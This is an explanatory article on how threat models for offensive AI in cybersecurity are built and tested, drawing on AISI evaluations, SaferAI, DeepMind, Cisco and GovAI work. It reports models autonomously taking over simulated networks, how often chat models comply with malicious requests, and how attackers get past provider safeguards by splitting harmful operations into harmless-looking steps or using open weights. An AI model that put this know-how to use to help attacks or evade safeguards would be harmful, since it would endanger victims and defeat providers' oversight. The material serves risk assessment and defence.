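# Threat models for offensive AI in cybersecurity: how they are built, tested and revised

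## What a threat model for offensive AI contains

A threat model is a written account of who might carry out an attack, against whom, by what steps and with what result. Security engineers use threat models to decide which parts of a computer system to protect first. Offensive AI is the use of AI to break into, spy on or damage other people's computer systems. As AI systems have become able to write code, find software flaws and operate other programs, AI developers, government institutes and academic researchers have begun to write threat models for offensive AI. They use these to decide what to test and when to restrict an AI model.

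Threat models are needed because an AI's test results don't directly show what it could do to real companies. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic's model had taken over a simulated company network from start to finish in 3 of 10 attempts. The attack had 32 steps, and AISI estimated that it would take people about 20 hours. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, once somebody had given it access. But the simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how a well-defended company would fare.

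In December, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved a much harder simulation in every completed run. This network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result could therefore overstate the danger to some firms and understate it for others, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

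### Capability test, threat model and risk model

In an invented example, five criminals make their living from ransomware. They break into firms, encrypt the files and demand payment. Their next target is an engineering firm with 300 employees, and they have a paid account with a commercial AI provider.

A capability test measures what an AI system can do under set conditions. A tester might build a network resembling the engineering firm's and count how often the model gains administrator control. The test includes neither the criminals nor the firm's staff.

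A threat model is a specific claim about who could carry out an attack, how, and with what result. One might be that five people with an account at an AI provider could get through a certain firm's defences by a given series of steps and do a given amount of damage. Anyone who knows the firm or the trade can dispute a particular part of this claim. They might point out that the firm pays a security company to watch its network at night, or that the AI provider would close the account on the second day.

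A risk model adds estimates of how many such groups try in a year, what share succeed, how much a success costs the victim, and how each figure would differ if the criminals had no AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine cases, partly through a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and discuss them in between.

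The common mistake is to estimate risk directly from a test result. Mythos Preview's 3 in 10 is a success rate against one undefended simulation. Nobody could use it to estimate the chance that the engineering firm loses its files without first writing down the attacker, the defences and the rest of the threat model.

### The parts

A usable threat model for offensive AI states six things.

| Part | What to write down | In the example |
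|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Skill, resources and aim | Five people who know ransomware and want money |
| Target | The kind of organisation and its defences | An engineering firm of 300; most software up to date, nobody watching at night |
| Access to AI | Which system, with what budget, and with or without safeguards | A paid account on a commercial model, safeguards on |
| Attack steps | The order of events, and where AI helps | Getting in, spreading through the network, copying and encrypting files, demanding payment; AI helps mainly with the spreading |
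| Harm | Who loses what | Two weeks of production, a ransom, customers' confidential drawings |
| Assumptions | Whatever else has to hold | The provider notices nothing; the firm's backups fail |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published the industry's own account of these parts in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The report draws on discussions among the members' experts. It recommends that a company start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure, using past disasters like the NotPetya malware as a guide. The company should then write detailed scenarios, each combining a specific attacker, target and type of attack. Each scenario should also include the software flaws, the techniques, the stages of the attack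 and the estimated impact. The company should state its assumptions about the tools, skills and resources the attack requires, and identify the bottleneck, the step whose difficulty or cost most hinders attackers. It should then link the scenario to tests of the AI model, and update the threat model as news of real attacks comes in.

This is close to the table above, except that the Forum's list for a scenario has no separate entry for the attacker's access to the AI system, which has to fit somewhere under tools and resources. Access can decide the outcome. AISI switched off the safeguards of the models that solved Zero Energy. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits a provider uses to try to stop misuse, and the five criminals with their commercial account would face all of them. A group running a model on its own machines would not face the provider's monitoring.

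Starting from the worst outcomes can also miss harm that builds up across smaller attacks. An attack that sets an engineering firm back two weeks will not appear on anyone's list of catastrophes, but a thousand such attacks might add up to one. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that how to treat help spread over many novice attackers, compared with help that lets a single attacker cause enormous harm, is still an open question.

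Analysts have standard vocabularies for some parts of a threat model. The kill chain describes the steps of a cyberattack as ordered stages, from reconnaissance (studying the target) to the attacker's final objective. MITRE ATT&CK is a more detailed public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that defenders have observed in real attacks. Analysts also distinguish zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's maker does not know about, from one-day vulnerabilities, which are public but not yet fixed everywhere. Prompt updates protect the engineering firm against most one-days but do little against a zero-day.

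Many analysts describe the attacker using a scale from the RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Its five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5, range from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The ransomware group belongs well below the top. The scale comes from a study of the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and RAND has since applied it to the theft of research secrets. It can also be used for attacks on ordinary firms, but a level describes what an attacker could do without AI, so analysts need other evidence to judge how far AI moves the attacker up the scale.

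Much of that evidence comes from exercises. In a capture-the-flag task, the model solves a self-contained security puzzle to find a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model must carry out many connected steps; both of the AISI results above come from ranges. Results from either kind of exercise depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts, training or computing budget. A weak result may therefore mean that the testers put in too little effort. A proof of concept shows that something can be done at least once under stated conditions, so a single complete takeover by Mythos Preview would have been enough for one.

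### Help for a human attacker, and attack without one

The criminals could use AI in two different ways to attack the engineering firm. They might do the work themselves and consult the model when they get stuck, or they might give it the firm's name and leave it to carry out the attack.

Uplift is the change that AI assistance makes relative to a baseline, which is the estimated level of attacks and harm with little or no use of AI. If the group used to need three weeks to attack each firm and now needs one with AI, the two weeks saved are uplift, and so are any extra attacks it carries out in that time. Autonomy is the extent to which the system carries out attack steps without human direction. More autonomy doesn't necessarily mean more uplift. A novice may gain a great deal by following the advice of a model with no autonomy, while an expert team may gain little from a fully autonomous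 system that does what the team could already do, but less discreetly.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer commits to stronger precautions. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members' thresholds mostly concern AI that gives substantial help to people with little expertise, and AI that carries out complete attacks with no human involvement. It regards the second as a leap because the skill and working hours of human operators limit an assisted attack, whereas an autonomous system could work on many targets at once, day and night.

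Uplift and autonomy also call for different tests. To measure uplift, researchers need a controlled trial in which some participants have the AI and others have only a search engine or existing tools. They can measure autonomy on a range with no human attacker. Help Net Security noted in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that AISI did not measure how much the two OpenAI models could help a person. Zero Energy therefore gives only indirect support to a threat model in which the five criminals do most of the work themselves.

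### Why capability alone does not measure risk

Even a perfect measurement of what a model can do would not show whether criminals use it or how much damage follows. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025), by Lukošiūtė and Swanda of the technology company Cisco, centres its critique of the whole field on this omission. Lukošiūtė and Swanda pointed out that risk assessment in other industries involves identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating the consequences. Testing a language model on security tasks identifies a hazard and only begins to estimate its frequency, yet many researchers present the score as evidence of risk.

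To fill the gap, Lukošiūtė and Swanda listed other factors to examine. Attackers are more likely to adopt an AI tool if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many more victims at once, requires little expertise, or helps, or at least does not hinder, their efforts to get past defences. The damage depends on who adopts the tool, whether it enables a new kind of attack, and whether it enables people to carry out attacks who previously could not.

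Lukošiūtė and Swanda's example was phishing, the use of deceptive messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Language models write fluent phishing emails cheaply, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sharp drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that writing the email was probably never the bottleneck. The figures are consistent with that conclusion but don't establish it, because counts of reported attacks would miss a change in how many victims each attack catches. They also acknowledged that adoption might simply be gradual.

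Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* made a similar observation about newer models. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair warning against inferring harm from benchmark scores, but it is weaker as reassurance. The lack of a catastrophe could mean that safeguards worked, that criminals were slow to act, or that the capability was never the bottleneck, and each explanation would imply something different about the next launch.

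Lukošiūtė and Swanda then worked through one case in full: an attacker who does the hacking and asks an ordinary chat assistant questions. They wrote 100 requests for help with techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, each in a neutral version that a system administrator might use and a version that revealed a malicious purpose. They put both versions to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro five times. The models complied with 90 to 99 per cent of the neutral requests and 64 to 81 per cent of the openly malicious ones. They complied with only 8 to 34 per cent of an older set of blunt requests for help with computer crime, which suggests that tests with crude wording make refusals look far more effective than they are. Claude answered 55 per cent of the neutral requests correctly, GPT-4 52 per cent and Gemini 33 per cent.

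The authors judged the risk to be moderate, even though refusals hardly got in the way and about half the answers were right. An assistant of this kind made attackers somewhat faster, so the five criminals would have finished their work on the engineering firm a little sooner. It also helped attackers learn, but it did not greatly reduce their costs or increase the number of victims they could reach. The authors saw no reason to think it helped anyone escape detection. All sorts of attackers might want it, including state-backed groups, but it sped up known techniques and was useful mainly to people who already had some knowledge.

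That verdict seems sensible for the chat assistants of early 2025, but it involves more judgement than a reader might expect from the percentages. The framework doesn't weight its factors, so another analyst could put more emphasis on the state-backed groups and reach "high" from the same evidence. The 100 requests also included none about gaining initial access or moving from one machine to another, partly because the authors chose techniques whose answers they could mark automatically. If those steps are the bottleneck for the ransomware group, the accuracy figures provide little evidence about that bottleneck.

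The model results are now out of date. Lukošiūtė and Swanda named developments that would change their verdict, including tools that automate a ransomware group's work after the break-in, which would save labour and allow more attacks. According to Help Net Security, a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, probably less than a day's pay for a skilled human tester. The cost saving that was missing in 2025 now exists, at least for an attacker who can get such a model without its safeguards. Adoption has increased too. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but does not indicate how much the AI contributed.

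One objection to the whole approach, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda discussed themselves, is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so researchers should test widely and treat the results as an early warning. They replied that time and money are limited and somebody has to set priorities. Later events have at least partly supported the objection. An analyst guided by criminal adoption in early 2025 would have had little reason to spend months building simulated networks that no model could yet take over. AISI had been making its tests harder since 2023, so it had such a test ready when Mythos Preview arrived.

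## Choosing the attacker, the target and the attacker's access to AI

Analysts can study only a few of the attacks that AI might help with. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, led by the research organisation SaferAI, describes how its team chose among them in enough detail for others to dispute the choice. The team considered five features of an attack: the attacker, the target, the type of attack, the intent and the defences. It dropped the last two because the attacker and the type of attack largely determine the intent, and the target largely determines the defences.

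The team then categorised attackers by RAND's five operational capacity levels. For targets, it took the sectors on the American and British governments' lists of critical infrastructure and sorted them into four groups: organisations with money or valuable data, such as banks, hospitals and commercial firms; organisations that interest foreign states, such as defence manufacturers and government offices; plants that depend on industrial control systems, such as power and water companies; and transport and emergency services. For types of attack, it started from seven categories that other researchers had drawn from real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Some of these covered only part of an attack (phishing, for example, is often just a way to gain access), so the team worked with cybersecurity experts to describe whole attacks, such as ransomware, data theft and industrial sabotage.

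Five levels of attacker, four groups of target and six types of attack make 120 combinations. To narrow these down, the team favoured attacks that were common in the past, dropped those it thought unrealistic, kept only those where it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, and removed near-duplicates. Four cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds helped revise the list over several rounds, and nine scenarios remained. The team measured all harm in US dollars, including harm from espionage and from sabotage that could kill people.

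| Attacker | Target | Type of attack |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and business email fraud |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Data theft and extortion, using bought passwords |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or data | Phishing and password-stealing malware, to sell access to other criminals |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or data | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
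| OC3 | Small companies with money or data | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen files |
| OC3 | Large companies with money or data | Ransomware, with a threat to publish stolen files |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage and disruption |
| OC5 | Organisations that interest states | Espionage |

The example of the five criminals and the engineering firm is closest to SaferAI's scenario of a ransomware attack on a small company. SaferAI paired that scenario with the same attack on a large company, and made a similar pair for attacks on infrastructure, to find out whether AI lets attackers take on bigger and better-defended targets.

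The selection rules are sensible, but each has a drawback. The team ruled out hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure because hobbyists generally can't do it. That is true of hobbyists without AI, but one purpose of a threat model is to test whether it stays true with AI. The pairs of scenarios test whether a given attacker can move up to a harder target, but no pair tests whether a weaker attacker with AI can succeed against the same target.

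The team kept only scenarios in which it expected uplift, so even if AI raises the risk in most of the nine, we can conclude little about cyberattacks in general. Its preference for attacks with a long history also made it less likely to include attacks that criminals have so far avoided because they weren't profitable.

### Which targets become worth attacking

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, looked at exactly those attacks. Their attacker is a capable criminal group, the kind that already develops ransomware or runs large phishing campaigns. It can use the best AI models, it wants as much money as possible, and it is short of both cash and working hours. They summed up its position in a simple formula:

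value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding a flaw and building the attack

An attack breaks even when the number of victims equals the cost of the attack divided by what each victim yields. Suppose, with invented figures, that each victim yields $1. One program has 10 million users and costs $1 million to attack. Another has 10,000 users and costs $50,000 to attack. If each attack reaches every user, the first makes $9 million and the second loses $40,000. Carlini and colleagues argue that criminals leave obscure software alone because it is cheaper to attack, but not a thousand times cheaper. If AI cuts the cost of the second attack to $2,000, that attack makes $8,000, and its break-even point falls from 50,000 users to 2,000. At that cost, attackers could profit from programs with only a few thousand users, of which there are a great many.

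AI might also raise the profit from each victim. Criminals who infect thousands of computers do much the same thing to all of them, since nobody has time to read every victim's files and work out what that person would pay most to protect. Carlini and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this reading, using half a million emails from the energy company Enron. The model found over 600 passwords, with more than 95 per cent correct. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300, with just under 70 per cent correct. The model cost $60 to $100 to run and the older tool $1.50. They calculated that the model would still be more profitable if each password was worth more than 40 cents, assuming that removing false finds cost nothing.

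In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) adopted this attacker almost unchanged. The attacker is technically skilled, wants money, is limited mainly by a shortage of labour, and lacks a state's resources. They added that neglected devices and niche web services can give access to more important systems. A system worth little to a criminal in itself may still be worth attacking if it sits inside a power company's network.

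SaferAI grouped targets by sector and, in places, by size. If the economic argument holds, it would also be useful to sort them by how many other organisations run the same software and how well that software is maintained. If the engineering firm uses a specialised design program with 400 customers worldwide, the program's obscurity has given the firm some protection, which cheap AI labour would weaken.

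Both papers also treat errors as a minor problem. They assume that if 10 per cent of attacks fail because the AI reported a flaw that didn't exist, the criminals lose 10 per cent of their income. That is right only if failed attacks have no other consequences. A failed break-in can set off an alarm, and once the software's maker learns of a real flaw, it can fix it for every remaining victim. The formula also leaves out the work of negotiating with victims and laundering the money after a successful attack, which increases with the number of victims.

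Neither paper measured what criminals do. Zhuo and colleagues considered the objection that attackers need stealth and discipline and will be slow to trust an unpredictable tool, and replied that phishing kits were also unreliable at first but spread because they were cheap. The comparison is reasonable, but the phishing figures that Lukošiūtė and Swanda cited show that making one step cheaper doesn't necessarily produce a visible rise in crime. And because Zhuo and colleagues borrowed their attacker from the earlier paper, the two papers' agreement isn't independent support.

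### States and novices

Carlini and colleagues left states out because states already have the resources they need and because the models of early 2025 were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The comparison with experts is now out of date. In AISI's Zero Energy test, according to Help Net Security, the two OpenAI models were given only an objective, and they formed hypotheses, ran experiments, built their own tools and devised new techniques. The argument about resources was also weak, because even a large intelligence service has a limited number of skilled operators and many targets.

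The profit formula still fits states poorly. An agency spying on a foreign ministry does not gain by adding ten thousand random victims, and it may lose access that took years to build if a single attempt is discovered. It could therefore rule out a tool with a failure rate that a ransomware group would accept. A scenario for a state has to give much more weight to stealth and to the value of one particular secret.

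Novices depart from the assumption in another way, because they lack knowledge and extra hours would not help them much. In the formula, their cost of building an attack is prohibitive, and AI might lower it to a level they can afford. The main effect would then be to increase the number of attackers, which a formula for one attacker's profit does not include. To model novices, an analyst has to estimate how many people would like to carry out an attack but currently can't, which is hard to do from crime records because those people don't appear in them.

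### How the attacker gets the AI

SaferAI assumed that every attacker has complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, either by bypassing its safeguards or by using a modified open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). This assumption keeps the calculation manageable but ignores real differences in how much access attackers have.

The five criminals use a commercial account, so they have to get past the provider's safeguards. Zhuo and colleagues doubted that filters would prevent misuse, because filters usually judge one request or answer at a time, and a harmful operation can consist of steps that each look harmless. Even so, the provider could close the account halfway through an attack, which would delay the group and perhaps end the attack. A threat model that assumes complete access leaves out this setback.

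Some models are available only to selected customers, or to nobody outside the company. An outsider would have to steal such a model or imitate it. The attacker's capability matters most here, since a five-person ransomware group is unlikely to steal a leading laboratory's model weights, but a highly capable state might. Other developers can imitate a model by training a new one on its outputs, a method known as distillation. The Decoder reported that the US science adviser Michael Kratsios had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. The accusation is unproven, but analysts should consider the possibility of distillation before assuming that a restricted model will stay out of reach.

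With open weights, users can remove the safeguards themselves, and the developer can't withdraw the model after release.

Access also determines how far an attacker can improve a model. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, a study from Princeton University, examined five things an attacker could do:

- let the AI try the same task again;
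- give it more steps in each attempt;
- revise its instructions after a failure;
- train it on its own successes;
- change the way it plans its work and uses its tools.

The attacker could get no help from human experts or a stronger model, and had a budget of eight hours on one high-end AI chip, which cost less than $36.

The AI was an open-weight model of moderate size, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, and the main test was a set of capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. It initially solved 58 per cent of the test tasks on a single attempt. Within the budget, the best approach raised this score by more than 40 per cent in relative terms, to above 81 per cent. Revising the instructions helped most. Training the model on just 33 successful runs also improved its results on tasks it had not trained on.

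Part of this gain comes from the scoring method. The 58 per cent is for one attempt, while the higher figure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. If every task had the same 58 per cent chance, a second try would raise the score to 82 per cent (1 − 0.42²). Real tasks vary, and the model fails some of them every time, so retries help less than that. An attacker who can try again may not care where the gain comes from.

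An attacker often can't retry freely. Wei and colleagues separated situations that he can reset from those he can't. He can study a copy of a program on his own computer as often as he likes, but he can't keep guessing at a login page that locks the account after a few wrong tries. When he has only one chance at the target, he loses the gains that retrying brings for little computing. He can still prepare the AI beforehand, but in the study this took more computing and brought less improvement. The criminals could rehearse on a copy of the engineering firm's design software, but they would then have to get through the firm's live network more or less at the first attempt.

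The 40 per cent figure is not a reliable guide to other models. The comparison under a fixed budget used one model and 36 easy tasks, so a single task is worth nearly three percentage points. A stronger model might gain less because it starts higher, or more because it learns better from its failures. The methods were also simple, and a determined attacker could do more. The main lesson from Wei and colleagues is their recommendation that testers keep raising the number and length of attempts until the score stops improving, and show that it has stopped.

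Wei's later summary in *The “Bubble” of Risk* pointed out that a provider also gives attackers more freedom if it allows unlimited queries or lets customers train its models further. The criminals' commercial account might therefore give them several of the same freedoms as long as it stays open.

### From a lag to a date

Most of the strongest models are closed, meaning that users can access them only through the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model with the closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between their releases.

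On short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind closed models: it matched those from February. AISI used 70 of these tasks, from exercises for people with no security background to problems for specialists with over ten years' experience, and allowed five attempts at each. On cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. It got about as far as a closed model from November 2025 on The Last Ones, the 32-step company network that Mythos Preview had taken over in April. AISI put less trust in the range result because it had few ranges to compare. It also couldn't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the security skills or because it lost track of a long task.

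The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length run on a range cost about $85 with the closed models Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker who chooses targets by Carlini and colleagues' formula may do better with a weaker model at a seventieth of the closed models' price.

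The lag between closed and open models can be used to put dates in a threat model. If a closed model shows a dangerous ability today and open models are four to seven months behind, criminals might have that ability without the provider's safeguards in four to seven months. AISI calls this interval preparation time, because defenders with access to the closed model can use it to find and fix weaknesses first. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so criminals might have its abilities between August and November 2026. AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, and counting from that date gives April to July 2027. This second estimate is probably somewhat late, because AISI measures the lag from a model's release, not from the publication of a test.

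Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July with the weights due to follow within days, provided an early check on the April forecast. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. In a separate test of building attacks from known flaws in a browser component, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, full control over what the program runs, while the best models did so in an average of 20 of 41 cases.

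The first complete takeover by an open-weight model came three months after Mythos Preview's, sooner than forecast, but open-weight models were not yet as reliable as Mythos Preview. The security company Irregular found a similar pattern. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 solved part of a test on which closed models had first succeeded in early 2026. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on that test. The closed models were still better at sustaining a long operation.

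Which date to use depends on the attacker. A ransomware group that can try ten similar firms may be content with one success in ten, so the first date applies. A state with only one chance at a well-guarded network needs the reliability that comes later. But a state that can steal a closed model's weights doesn't have to wait for an open model.

The estimated lag of open models also depends on the measure. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry, bases its estimate on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests and a newer open model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI put the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at only four months, so an analyst who relied on that figure would probably expect dangerous cyber abilities in open models too soon.

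The lag in months is also a poor measure of how much weaker the open models are. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber task the best models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a lag of four to seven months means that closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as open models can. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, so the same lag may now mean a larger difference in capability.

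AISI warned that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump those two models made. If they don't, the lag will grow and the forecast dates will move later. There is also reason to expect earlier dates, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and Wei and colleagues' results suggest that attackers could improve them for very little money.

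## Splitting an attack into steps and finding what limits it

Once analysts have chosen a scenario, they divide the attack into steps and ask which step AI would have to make easier for the risk to rise much. As an example with invented figures, suppose the five criminals must complete five steps at the engineering firm, and their chance of completing each one doesn't depend on how the others went.

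| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get an employee to respond to a message | 0.8 |
| Obtain a working password | 0.9 |
| Gain administrator control of the network | 0.1 |
| Copy the confidential drawings | 0.8 |
| Encrypt the files | 0.9 |

The attack succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 5.2 per cent. An AI tool that raises the chance of gaining administrator control from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the attack five times as likely to succeed. A tool that writes better messages, raising the chance of a response from 0.8 to 1.0, makes it only 1.25 times as likely. Even if AI made every step certain except gaining administrator control, the criminals would still fail nine times out of ten.

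Real attacks depart from this arithmetic in several ways. One is that steps often depend on each other, because a firm that is careless about one thing tends to be careless about others. If two steps each succeed half the time on average and are independent, both succeed in 25 per cent of attacks. But if half of all firms are careless, and each step works 90 per cent of the time at those firms and 10 per cent of the time at the rest, both succeed in 41 per cent of attacks.

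Attackers can also retry. Ten independent attempts at a step with a 0.1 chance of success give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success, which would raise the criminals' overall chance to about 34 per cent. However, they only get all ten attempts if nobody notices the first nine. If they instead try 20 similar firms, with a 5.2 per cent chance at each, they have roughly a two in three chance of succeeding at least once.

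Finally, attackers can change their route. The criminals might buy administrator access from another group instead of gaining it themselves. If buying works 40 per cent of the time and they can try only one route, an AI tool that raises their own chance of gaining access from 10 to 30 per cent makes no difference, because buying is still more likely to work. An analyst who had left out the option of buying would have predicted that the tool would triple their success.

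### Google DeepMind's estimates of cost by stage

The chain describes a single attempt, but how many attempts attackers make depends partly on the time, money and expertise each one takes. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind; third version, April 2025) argues that the main danger is AI drastically reducing what attackers need for stages that used to take a lot of these resources. It compares its method to measuring inflation: evaluators choose a basket of typical attacks, estimate the resources each stage takes, and track how AI changes those amounts.

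To fill the basket, they analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued across more than 20 countries. They also used breach records from the security company Mandiant and a public database of major incidents. They looked for attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI, and settled on seven archetypes:

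- phishing;
- malware, including ransomware;
- flooding a service with traffic until it fails;
- intercepting communication between two parties;
- zero-day attacks;
- attacks on the database behind a website;
- attacks on a website's visitors through the site itself.

The catalogue is good evidence of where attackers have tried to use AI, at least where Google could see them, but much weaker evidence of where AI helped them, since an attempt may fail.

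To estimate costs, Rodriguez and colleagues chose thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards and asked ten of Google's offensive security experts what it would take to repeat them. Each expert took two attacks and estimated, for every stage, how many days a Google security expert of median skill would need without AI and what that person would have to buy. A second expert then commented on or compared estimates for each attack. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars using a salary of $500,000, and called any stage that took at least 10 per cent of the total a bottleneck.

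| Stage | What the attacker does | Attacks where it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Studies the target | 7 | 19% |
| Weaponization | Prepares the malware or other means of attack | 9 | 36% |
| Delivery | Gets it to the target | 4 | 8% |
| Exploitation | Uses a weakness to break in | 4 | 10% |
| Installation | Secures a lasting foothold | 2 | 3% |
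| Command and control | Directs the malware from outside | 3 | 6% |
| Actions on objectives | Steals, encrypts or destroys | 5 | 18% |

Under this definition an attack can have several bottlenecks, and the thirteen attacks had 34 between them. The costs of the stages add up, whereas their probabilities multiply, so making one stage free saves only that stage's share of the total cost. If AI made weaponization free and changed nothing else, an attack with this average breakdown would still cost 64 per cent as much as before, and an attacker with a fixed budget could afford about 1.6 times as many attacks. If AI instead made free a stage that takes 10 per cent of the cost, the attacker could afford only 1.1 times as many.

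These percentages apply to an attacker with the skills of a Google expert. A novice who can't build the malware, however much he spends, never reaches the other stages, so AI help with weaponization could matter far more to him than 36 per cent suggests. A single case can also change the dollar averages greatly. Actions on objectives cost an average of $525,000, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds, an espionage operation discovered in 2020.

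Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks that covered the bottlenecks. The model could issue up to 30 commands per task. It solved 11 tasks: both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often got command syntax wrong or kept trying small variations on a failed idea. The team concluded that AI could mainly help attackers work faster and at a larger scale, and that this model could not give them breakthrough abilities. Newer models can complete whole simulated attacks, so the scores are now only of historical interest.

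The breakdown by skill is still a useful example of how to read test scores alongside costs. The model's success rate was 40 per cent on staying hidden, 30 per cent on developing malware, 11 per cent on gathering information and 6 per cent on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues linked staying hidden mainly to installation and to command and control, which together made up less than a tenth of the cost in their expert survey. The model therefore did best where there was little money to save. Its skill at staying hidden could still be harmful, because an attacker who stays hidden is more likely to finish the job. The survey couldn't measure this benefit because the experts were pricing attacks that had already worked.

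The framework is also meant to help defenders decide where to spend money. A company can look for gaps by comparing the stages that AI is making cheaper with the stages its defences cover. Its red team, which attacks the company's systems to test them, can imitate how a known hacking group would work with AI. The company can then judge each defence by how much it raises costs for an attacker who uses AI. Rodriguez and colleagues thought existing AI tests concentrated too much on exploiting vulnerabilities and neglected reconnaissance, evasion and keeping a foothold. If the engineering firm followed that advice, it might pay for someone to watch the network at night before buying another course on spotting phishing emails.

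### Computer worms: one hard task

A worm is malware that spreads from computer to computer without the attacker having to break into each one. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026), of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, studied worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data on large numbers of machines. They concluded that developing what they call an elite exploit limits who can launch such a worm more than any other task.

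An exploit is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. Halstead and Righetti call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run programs on the machine remotely, gives the attacker at least an administrator's powers, and works on more than 10 million systems.

Halstead and Righetti's main evidence comes from a natural experiment. In April 2017 the Shadow Brokers published elite exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which were plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. If the other tasks in building a worm had been nearly as hard as developing the exploits, the attackers would probably have needed longer. Halstead and Righetti also pointed out that from 1998 to 2005 individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected thousands to tens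 of millions of systems. But security has improved since then, and the recent major attacks have come from states.

The 2017 leak shows that organisations with capable staff had lacked the exploits. It is weaker evidence about individuals, who might obtain an elite exploit and then fail at something a state finds routine. The older worms provide some evidence about individuals, who did manage the other tasks, but against much weaker defences. The experts and forecasters whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed broadly agreed that developing the exploit was much harder than any other task, in many cases at least ten times harder. If it takes ten times as much work as all the other tasks together, AI that eliminated this work would cut the total to an eleventh. Eliminating the work of weaponization in DeepMind's average attack would save a much smaller share.

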